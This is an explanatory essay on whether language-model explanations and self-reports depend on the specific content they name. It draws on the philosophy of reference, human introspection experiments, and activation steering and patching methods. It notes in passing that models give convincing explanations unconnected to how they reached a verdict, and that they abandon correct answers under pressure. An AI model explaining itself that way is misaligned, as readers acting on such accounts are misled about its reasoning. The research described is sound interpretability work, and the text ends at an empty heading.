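# Do Model Explanations Refer to the Specific Content They Name?

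## What does it mean for an explanation to refer to what it names?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, readily explain their output. A model can give a reason for turning down a loan application, point to the fault in a program, or state that it is unsure of an answer. People act on these explanations by contesting the decision, fixing the fault, or looking up the answer elsewhere, so it matters whether an explanation depends on the particular thing it names or whether the model would have produced much the same words anyway.

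Suppose a model reviews forty lines of code and replies that the code is unsafe because line 12 passes user input straight into a database query. An engineer replaces line 12 with a harmless line and runs the review again. The model again replies that the code is unsafe because of line 12, but describes a different fault. Something else in the program, perhaps an outdated library or a comment about passwords, produced the "unsafe" verdict, and the model supplied a line to go with it. The original line 12 may really have been dangerous, but then the first reply was correct only by luck. A programmer who rewrites line 12 because of that reply leaves in place whatever caused the verdict.

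Explanations of this sort fall into three kinds. The first is a reason drawn from the input, where the model cites something in the prompt as the ground for a decision, such as an applicant's income when it rejects a loan application. A reader can look up the income but can't see from it whether a different income would have changed the decision. The second is a reported flaw, a claim that a text or program contains a fault, usually with a place and a type. A reader can check the fault, but a report that passes the check may still have come from a general impression that something was off. The third is a report of the model's own internal state, for example that it is uncertain, or that the idea of the ocean has come up although nobody mentioned it. Readers can't look up such a state, and the nearest thing to a record of it is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network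 computes at each layer for each word. Researchers have to measure or alter the activations to learn whether the report follows them.

### Plausible and faithful

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it fits human reasoning, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. A model may reach a wrong answer by bad reasoning and then describe that reasoning accurately, which makes the explanation faithful but unconvincing. It may also give a convincing argument that played no part in producing its answer.

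Herrewijnen and colleagues judge models' self-explanations to be "highly plausible, questionably faithful". Plausibility is expected because developers train models to write coherent and helpful text. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing them with human-written ones, and neither method requires looking at what the model computed. In studies they review, readers often found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

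One of the paper's reasons for doubting faithfulness is that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate information about how it reached that answer. This reason seems insufficient, because the activations the model computed while reading the code are still available when it writes the explanation, so the explanation could draw on whatever determined the verdict. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

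Whether an explanation is good enough also depends on what the reader wants it for. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2023) separate explanations of a process (why did this behaviour occur?) from justifications of a decision (why is this behaviour correct?). If line 12 really is dangerous, the sentence about line 12 is a good justification however the model arrived at it, and a programmer hunting for bugs may need nothing more. An auditor who wants to predict what the model will do with the next program needs an explanation of the process. Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful when further observations don't contradict the picture of the system it gives the reader, and they consider faithfulness useful for this but not necessary. By that standard, the line 12 explanation succeeds until someone makes an observation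 that contradicts it, for example by editing line 12 and finding that the model's output doesn't change as the explanation led them to expect.

### Caused by a state, or about it

An explanation can be caused by a state inside the model without being about that state, so finding the cause is not enough to show that the explanation is faithful. For example, the reviewing model might have an internal state of general alarm that reliably produces the sentence "line 12 is unsafe". The sentence depends on the alarm, since switching the alarm off would remove it, but it gives no information about line 12.

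Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to explain how a thought can be about anything. On a causal theory of mental content, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the recent discussion to Dennis Stampe, who in 1977 considered a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both twins, so likeness can't make it a picture of Judy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

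It is hard to say what counts as "the right part". Suppose a mental symbol occurs when its owner sees a dog and also when its owner gets a blow to the head. A theory of meaning has to explain why the symbol means *dog*, when *dog-or-blow-to-the-head* fits its causes better. This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor put in its best-known form in 1984. A theory that cannot solve it cannot account for mistakes. When a fox in poor light sets off the symbol, we would naturally say that somebody has mistaken a fox for a dog, but if the symbol means *dog-or-fox*, nobody has made an error. The encyclopedia also lists LSD, brain tumours and well-placed microelectrodes as stray causes. Using microelectrodes this way is similar to what researchers now do when they alter a language model's activations.

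One reply is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, which excludes the microelectrodes and the fox in the fog. But even in good light, a dog produces the symbol by way of an image on the retina, so the symbol could equally mean the image. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this second puzzle the distality problem, and they call the task of solving both puzzles with one theory "the hard problem". Other philosophers have appealed to biological function or the idea that foxes trigger the symbol only because dogs do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no approach is generally accepted.

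Research on model explanations doesn't need to solve this puzzle, because English speakers have already settled what the words "line 12" mean. But the puzzle still raises a problem about evidence. If a fault on line 12 and a general alarm can both produce the words "line 12 is unsafe", a reader learns only that one or the other has occurred.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, turns this into a requirement for models' self-reports. A self-report is evidence only if its "I" refers to the system that produces it and the state it reports helped cause the report. A tape of someone saying that it is raining has the same content as the original remark, but a listener learns nothing from it about today's weather. Šekrst's test for the causal requirement is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

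Models' statements about consciousness can have a well-documented source other than the internal states they describe. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in the text used to train two families of small open models. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) of one collection used for the first phase of training, but it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in a set of example dialogues used for a later phase. A model that learned the phrase from those dialogues would produce it whatever its internal states were like. Šekrst points out that this discredits trained denials of consciousness as much as trained affirmations. It doesn't rule out a contribution from internal states, since people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings.

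Intervening inside a model does not by itself show whether an explanation refers to what it names. Šekrst discusses an experiment in which Kim and colleagues took activations from responses that affirmed consciousness, subtracted activations from responses that denied it, and added the difference to a running model, which then produced claims of consciousness. This shows that the claim depends on the model's preparation for making it, but leaves open whether the claim depends on anything it is about. Similarly, an experimenter who strengthens the activations that precede the words "line 12" will get those words without learning whether the model used that line. Systems trained to put activations into words have a further problem, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A sentence can identify the right state but misdescribe what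 that state does.

Reports depend on the content they name to different degrees. A content-specific report, at one end of the scale, names something different when that content changes and the same thing when only other things change. A general-state report, at the other end, is triggered by a broad condition such as alarm or anomaly, and what it names does not depend on what caused the condition. Suppose an engineer plants a fault on line 12 of a hundred programs, and on line 30 of a hundred copies. A model that names line 12 for ninety of the originals and two of the copies is close to the content-specific end. A model that names line 12 for forty of each is at the general-state end, even though it is right about forty of the originals. Parts of the same report can also differ. The type of fault it names may depend on the code while the line number does not. A general-state report can still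 be useful. If it reliably indicates that something is wrong, the programmer has good reason to check the program, but no particular reason to start at line 12.

### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists have asked much the same question about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students answered that it was the best-known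 detergent or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly do not observe the process that produces their responses. Instead, they judge what would plausibly cause such a response and report that. The best support comes from a study in which 152 students read a harrowing scene from a novel, some of them without a passage about a messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect, so those who had read it could have given their answer without observing what caused their reaction. The theory also allows for true reports when the real cause happens to be the obvious one. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their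 own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the claim was unfalsifiable as stated, that it defined causes in a way that ruled out access to them from the start, and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed one of those studies, by Nisbett and Bellows, and found clear evidence that people did have access. Šekrst and Geld report that they also argued that effects measured across groups cannot show what any one person could or could not access. The detergent study illustrates this. If a cue raises the share of people giving an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of those who gave it would have done so without the cue. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be the true explanation, but the data don't show which people they are.

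A card trick avoided this problem. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the fifteen, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand participants the face they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% by the most generous count afterwards. Raters who did not know which reports followed a swap found those reports as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then compared 163 reports after unnoticed swaps with 228 ordinary ones, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very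 few differences. So it is hard to tell from a report's wording whether it describes the choice.

Because the experimenter knew which face each person had pointed to, some individual reports were certainly wrong. For example, one participant chose a blonde woman and then explained that the attraction was her dark hair. This is not a general-state report in any simple sense, because it names a real feature of the photograph in the participant's hand and would presumably have changed with the photograph. For a reason to be faithful, the named feature must influence both the decision and the words, and here it influenced only the words. A model could likewise describe line 12 with complete accuracy after reaching its verdict on other grounds.

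Other participants gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had originally chosen, such as a woman's smile when the woman in the substituted picture looked solemn. Most reports were too vague to assign to either face, so the experiment does not show how common each kind of reason is. In a 2021 study that Šekrst and Geld describe, Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface and found that reports draw on both internal evidence about the decision and outside feedback. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

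Smith and Miller had recommended asking when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) comes close to doing this. In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as rental homes, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's method from their choices and compared it with the report. Accuracy varied considerably, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that price and size are obvious reasons for choosing a home, so a good guess would often be right. That reply gets weaker the more people differ in how they choose, provided their reports reflect those differences.

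## What must a test of reference show?

An experimenter can run a language model twice on the same material with one thing changed, which nobody could do with Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. The experimenter can therefore test directly whether an explanation would have been different if the thing it names had been different. The strength of this evidence depends on which change the experimenter makes and on what else could have produced the same result.

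### Removing content and swapping it

The simplest change is to remove the named content. Suppose the code reviewer had stopped raising the alarm once the engineer replaced the database query on line 12 with a harmless line. That would show that something on line 12 mattered. But a model that names a database query whenever it raises the alarm, whatever the cause, would have behaved the same way, since removing the fault also removes the alarm.

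To tell these apart, the engineer has to swap the fault for a different one of the same kind, for example by replacing the unsafe query with a hard-coded password. A content-specific report will now name the password. A general-state report will still name a database query, or something unrelated to either fault. The engineer should also change things the report doesn't name, such as a comment elsewhere in the program, and check that the report stays the same.

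Philosophers of biology draw a similar distinction between permissive and instructive causes, which Calcott's (2017) *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* examines with formal measures of causation. The presence of one protein can set off the growth of an entire body part, but the protein works only as a switch. Weber's *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* compares a toggle switch with a dimmer, which gives much finer control over the light. Removing a fault can show that it works at least as a switch, but showing whether different faults produce different words requires swapping one fault for another.

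The two versions must not differ in any other way that the model could use. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes edits to gene-expression data for testing AI agents that analyse it. Some edits delete the gene being tested, and others move its activity to a different type of cell. The experimenters recomputed the relevant statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. During development, one agent still worked out a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. To prevent this, the experimenters passed every file, including the originals, through the same writing program.

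When an explanation gives the reason for a decision, both its wording and the decision have to change when the content is swapped. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of human-rights cases fixed and changed the treaty article that the model had to apply, for example from Article 8 (private and family life) to Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment). Six models named the article they were asked about in 80% to 100% of answers, which is unsurprising because the question contained the article and the prompt told them to name an authority. The verdict changed with the article in only 31% to 59% of cases.

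Part of the apparent response to the article may be instability, since merely rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models that Sadhu and colleagues tested this way. And an unchanged verdict may be correct, because the same facts can violate neither article. Sadhu and colleagues therefore prefer a sample in which the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles, where a model that applies each article correctly must change its verdict.

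### Two reviewers

Suppose that two models each review 300 documents. An experimenter has planted flaw A (a wrong date) in 100 of them and flaw B (a wrong total) in another 100, and has left 100 clean. Both reviewers flag 90 of the documents with flaw A, 90 of those with flaw B, and 10 of the clean ones. Whenever they flag a document, they also name a flaw. A confusion matrix sets out what each reviewer named against what was there:

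| Reviewer and flaw present | Names A | Names B | Reports no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1, flaw A | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1, flaw B | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| Reviewer 2, flaw A | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| Reviewer 2, flaw B | 18 | 72 | 10 |

Reviewer 1 names the right flaw in 90 of the 200 flawed documents, or 45%. But its two rows are identical, so it names each flaw just as often whether the document contains A or B. Specificity is the share of A documents in which a reviewer names A, minus the share of B documents in which it names A. For Reviewer 1 this is 54% minus 54%, or zero. Reviewer 2 names the right flaw in 72% of flawed documents, and its specificity is 72% minus 18%, or 54 percentage points.

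An editor could not see the difference from any single document. In 54 of the A documents, Reviewer 1 correctly says that the date is wrong, so an editor who checked only those reports would find no mistakes.

### Scoring detection and identification

Both reviewers are equally good at detection. The usual measure, d-prime, comes from the study of human perception and compares the hit rate $H$ with the false-alarm rate $F$:

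$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A hit rate of 90% lies 1.28 above the middle and a false-alarm rate of 10% lies 1.28 below it, so both reviewers have a d-prime of 2.56. A reviewer that flagged every document would have a d-prime of zero, even though it would catch every flaw.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is useful when reports come in degrees. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed document gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both reviewers score 0.90. AUROC can also use a stated confidence instead of a yes or no, which can matter when the yes-or-no answer never varies but the confidence does, as Ferrara (2026) found for one model in *Open-Weight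 Masked Introspection*.

Neither measure takes any account of the names. For those, mutual information measures how much knowing the flaw reduces uncertainty about the name. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, use it to define how specific a cause is to its effect. In Weber's account of their definition,

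$$I(E;\hat{C}) = H(E) - H(E \mid \hat{C})$$

where $H$ now stands for uncertainty (entropy), $E$ is the effect, and the hat on $C$ means that somebody has set the cause from outside. Setting the cause matters. In documents collected from an archive, wrong dates might occur mostly in old letters, and a reviewer that says "wrong date" whenever it sees an old letter would appear to be reading the dates.

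Reviewer 2 names A and B equally often among the 180 flawed documents it flags, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which it will name. Once we know which flaw is present, the split is 80–20, which leaves 0.72 bits. The mutual information between the name and the flaw is the difference, 0.28 bits. Reviewer 1 names A in 60% of the documents it flags, whichever flaw is present, so its mutual information is zero.

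Griffiths and colleagues point out that specificity in their sense is not well defined without a probability for each state of the cause. If 90% of the flawed documents had flaw A, Reviewer 2's mutual information would fall from 0.28 to 0.10 bits, even though its behaviour and the 54-point difference would be unchanged. Mutual information also measures dependence rather than correctness, so a reviewer that always said "B" for A and "A" for B would score a full bit. The confusion matrix is therefore worth reporting alongside it.

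When there are more than two possible causes, mutual information is more useful than a single difference, which can't cover them all. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used it in *Latent Introspection* to study concept injection, in which an experimenter adds a pattern associated with a concept to a model's activations and asks the model about it. They injected one of nine concepts and had the model choose from a list. Under the best of 24 prompts, the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice was 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17. This figure averages over large differences between concepts, since the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

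### Default guesses and near misses

Reviewer 1's 45% comes entirely from its habits, and the same habits would have scored higher on a different set of documents. With 150 A documents and 50 B documents, a reviewer that said "flaw A" every time it raised an alarm would be right in 135 of the 200, or 67.5%, with a specificity of zero. The chance level therefore depends on how well the model's default guess matches the test set, as well as on the number of possible answers.

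Models can have very strong default answers in practice. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into a large Qwen model. When the model reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. An experimenter who injected only "apple" might have concluded that the model was good at identifying injected concepts.

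One way to guard against counting default guesses as reference is to score the same answers against the wrong labels. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B, a model that handles both images and text, correctly named the injected concept in about a third of 150 trials. When they compared each answer with an unrelated concept from the list, none matched. Default guesses would have matched about as often with either set of labels.

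Wrong names can carry information too. Suppose four faults are equally common, two to do with security and two with arithmetic. A reviewer that always gets the family right but guesses within it will name the correct fault half the time, and the mutual information between the actual fault and the named one will be one bit out of a possible two. Because its mistakes stay within the right family, they show that its reports depend on the content, though more coarsely than the words suggest. Mistakes that are scattered across both families, or that always name the same fault, do not show this.

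Lederman and Mahowald apply this reasoning in reverse. They argue that if the model were sensitive to what had been injected, its wrong guesses should be related to it, and they were not. Their scoring weakens this argument, because they told the grader (another language model) to count semantically related names as correct. Most of the informative near misses would therefore never have been counted as wrong. The stronger evidence is that correct names were still much rarer than detections, even with this lenient scoring. A better procedure would score exact, related and unrelated names separately.

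### What each control excludes

In a *sham trial*, the experimenter changes nothing and asks the same question, to rule out the possibility that the model says yes regardless. The clean documents serve as sham trials for the two reviewers. But the result holds only for the prompt that produced it. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no false alarms when they numbered their trials from 1 to 10, but the words "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report an injected thought about apples. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues recorded 3 false alarms in 972 trials with their standard prompt. With a reworded prompt, the same model reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures of objects, giving associations such as "loyalty" for a dog.

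Sham trials can't exclude a bias that the intervention itself creates. An injection might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so experimenters also ask *unrelated questions* while it is in place. Easy questions are a weak control because an injection is unlikely to change an answer that the model is already certain of. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points on plain factual questions, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. On the question about injection, the largest shift was 39.1 points. Lederman and Mahowald tried questions closer in form to the real one. At one setting, injections led Qwen to agree 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

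The names need a similar check, since adding the pattern for "bread" may simply make the model more likely to output the word "bread". Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind. The model gave the exact concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% when they asked about injected thoughts. So in this case, the word's increased likelihood was not enough by itself to explain the higher rate.

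*Random perturbations* rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have produced the report. Most experimenters add a random pattern of the same length as the concept vector. Ferrara objects that a random pattern usually does less damage than a meaningful one of the same size, which makes the meaningful one look special. A stricter control adjusts the random pattern until it disturbs the model's next-word predictions as much as the concept vector does. This is difficult. Ferrara tried it on two models, coming within about 1% of the target on one and overshooting by about 40% on the other. For the document reviewers, the equivalent would be a different but equally alarming flaw, which the swap test provides.

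Even a well-matched random pattern can be too weak a control. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence stating that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. The sentence had a large effect on the answers, and Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations through which it might also affect the later explanation. In the most promising model, changing the activations along that direction had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matched geometry. Eftekharizadeh then used the same procedure to find a second direction, but scrambled the labels for which answer the expert had picked. This second direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the first direction's effect, so most of what looked like sensitivity to the expert's choice did not require information about that choice. Eftekharizadeh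 therefore defines specificity as the effect of the real intervention minus the effect of a matched intervention that lacks information about the identity of the thing tested.

An *outside observer* control excludes reports that anyone could have produced by reading the visible text. Ferrara gives only that text to a separate copy of the model and asks it the same questions. If the altered model has begun to write oddly about the sea, the copy can guess "ocean" too. A report about an internal state has to be more accurate than the copy's guesses. This control doesn't apply to the two reviewers, because a flaw in a document can properly be found by reading the document.

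The observer can be very simple. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. One label concerned the strength of a model's existing belief when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma 3 27B predicted this label correctly 48% of the time, while a classifier given only two names from the material, without context, was correct 57% of the time. Predicting the label this well therefore did not require access to the model's activations, even though the label was computed from them.

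Singh and colleagues also point out that no accuracy score can distinguish between two claims that are true on the same trials. In the standard injection experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model responding to either will get the same score. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to create trials on which only one is true. Singh and colleagues did this by using the prompt alone to make the model's state unusual.

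The last control is to ask *the same question about another subject*. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studies models' numerical ratings of their own states and distinguishes specificity to the state from specificity to the subject. For the first, a rating of happiness should depend more on happiness than on interest. For the second, a model's rating of itself should differ from its rating of the user. A report can pass one test and fail the other.

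*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied the subject control to models' predictions of their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. After models had seen the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their actual rates at 0.24 on average. When a model was asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, its answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves correlated with that model's behaviour at 0.35. Without these two comparisons, the 0.24 could have been mistaken for modest self-knowledge.

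Changing which model a question asks about can accidentally change other parts of the test. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at some layers, Qwen reported injections less often when they asked whether *another* model had received one. They first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt, and they withdrew the interpretation after a first-person question in an equally long prompt produced similarly low rates.

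### When the test finds nothing

A specificity of zero may mean that the name doesn't depend on the content. It may also mean that there was nothing to report, that the test could not have registered a good report, or that the experimenter ran too few trials.

Blandfort and Pawar check whether there was anything to report by estimating how much of each behaviour was specific to the model. On their test of general capability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was model-specific, since models mostly did badly on the same subjects, so even perfect self-knowledge would hardly have shown up. They also calculate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the errors in measuring the behaviour.

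A *positive control* checks a test by running it on something that should pass. Ferrara trained a model to report the kind of alteration under study, and the model answered all 200 new trials correctly under the same scoring. A broken scoring procedure is therefore not a plausible explanation for why the untrained models performed at chance. For the document reviewers, the experimenter could use a simple program that checks dates and totals. If the program also scored zero, the problem would probably be in the planted flaws or the marking.

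The number of trials determines how small an effect the experiment can rule out. Reviewer 1's measured specificity was exactly zero, but with only 100 documents of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a true specificity of about 10 points. An *equivalence bound* quantifies this limit. The experimenter tests whether the true value is above some margin and, separately, whether it is below minus that margin. The bound is the smallest margin at which both possibilities can be rejected. At the usual 5% level, Reviewer 1's bound is about 12 points. With 1,000 documents of each kind, it would be about 4 points.

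In a very large experiment, by contrast, a difference from chance can be statistically significant but far too small to be useful. Ferrara had over 11,000 pairs of trials, enough for this to happen, so the equivalence bound of 0.15 percentage points of AUROC was more informative than the significance test.

Even a tight bound applies only to the route the experimenter tested. Eftekharizadeh holds that a failed control supports only the verdict "not established", because the content could influence the explanation through other parts of the network or in a form the chosen intervention doesn't affect.

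## How can one piece of content be changed inside a model?

Experimenters can leave the prompt alone and change the model's activations while it runs. They can add a concept, remove one, or copy a state from another run. This lets them look for the internal state that links a fault in the prompt to the model's words, whereas swapping the fault shows only whether the words depend on it. They can also test reports about states that the prompt doesn't mention, which editing the prompt can't do.

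### The residual stream

For each token, a model's activations at a given layer form a vector of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + u^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $u^{(\ell)}$ is that layer's update. Part of the update comes from attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and part from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

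Layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer stays in the stream unless later layers cancel it, and all of those layers can use it.

### Adding and removing a concept

Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of activations. To find such a direction, an experimenter runs the model on a set $P$ of texts that express the concept and a set $N$ of texts that don't, then subtracts one average activation from the other:

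$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} h_j - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

Steering adds this concept vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a simple way to make a vector for a single word. To get one for "bread", the experimenters would record the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, such as requesting information. In Gemma3-27B, the resulting vector is a list of 5,376 numbers, which they usually multiplied by 4 and added at layer 37. Vectors for different concepts were close to perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of 0.03 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). But the standard deviation was 0.28, so some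 pairs overlapped considerably.

To remove a concept, the experimenter first scales $v$ to length 1, written $\hat{v}$. The product $h \cdot \hat{v}$ measures how far $h$ extends in that direction, and subtracting that part projects the direction out:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0), subtracting the component of $h$ along $\hat{v}$ leaves (0, 4). Subtracting it once may not be enough, because later layers can write the same component back into the stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore describes removing a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of a model. Some instances of the behaviour remained even then, so the direction accounted for only most of it.

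### Copying a state from another run

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another, so it doesn't require a concept vector. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, at a chosen layer and position, with the saved one. If this shifts the model's prediction from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions maps where the information is.

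The activations also encode that the text is in English and that it states where something is. Setting an activation to zero removes all of this information, so the output may change because any part of it is missing. A patch from the Louvre prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would locate information about the language instead.

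An interchange intervention is a patch for which the experimenter has predicted the exact result. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates it with a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network first adds the first two numbers, holds their sum in one internal state, and then adds the third. We run it on [1, 3, 5], which gives 9, and on [4, 5, 6], which gives 15. Then we run it on [1, 3, 5] again, but replace that state with its value from the [4, 5, 6] run. If the state holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should add the third number, 5, and output 14.

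Other hypotheses predict other answers. If the state held only the first number, the network would compute 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. If it held the total of all three, the answer would be 15, and if the network didn't use the state, the answer would still be 9. Deleting the state is a weaker test because it would show that the network uses the state, but the hypothesis doesn't predict a specific answer. A row of zeros inside the network may not represent the number zero.

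A single answer of 14 could be a coincidence, so the experimenter repeats the swap with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A network that adds perfectly can still score badly on this measure if it reaches its answers by a different method from the one being tested.

In a language model, the content of interest rarely has a whole activation to itself. An experimenter who knows its direction can swap only that component and leave the rest of the activation in place:

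$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v} + (h' \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

where $h'$ is the activation from the other run. This removes the old value and puts the new one in its place.

### From Texas to California

The best-known swap in a commercial language model was done at the AI company Anthropic, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

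Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a *replacement model* that approximates the original using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. On the Dallas prompt, features for Texas were active, and the replacement model had connections from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

They then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed a group of features that promote saying a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. Both groups therefore affect the answer. For the swap, they ran a second prompt about the state containing Oakland and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

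The swap is better evidence than the deletions because it tested a prediction of one answer out of fifty state capitals. If the "Texas" features had represented only "some American state", replacing them with the "California" features should not have produced the capital of California.

The evidence from this case is limited because the features belong to the replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. The replacement reuses the original's attention patterns without explaining them, and error terms make up for what its features miss. Šekrst and Geld note that the experimenters measured the effect in the original model, where a badly wrong replacement would tend to predict effects that don't appear. This makes the check partly independent, but the original may still split the computation into different parts than the replacement does. Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence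 of a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, and they say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The experiment also concerns an answer rather than an explanation. A model could use its "Texas" state to find the capital and then draw on something else when asked to explain its answer.

### Word promotion

If an experimenter injects the concept "ocean" and the model's output describes a thought about the ocean, the injection may simply have made the word "ocean" more likely, without the output being a report of anything. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, found this effect on word probabilities across eleven models. When they steered strongly towards joy, for example, the most probable next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". *Emergent Introspective Awareness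 in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in Claude Opus 4.1, which mentioned the injected concept more often as injections got stronger, even when answering unrelated yes-or-no questions.

One check, used in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), is to put the concept vector through the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, and see where the concept's word ranks. If the word ranks near the top, the vector promotes it directly. Even if the word ranks low, later layers may convert the vector into it, so the first-word question is still needed.

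Word promotion might explain part of the "Sacramento" result, if the California features make words associated with California more likely in general. Asking for the state's largest city after the same swap would help settle this. If the model uses the features to represent the state, it should answer "Los Angeles".

### Overlapping directions

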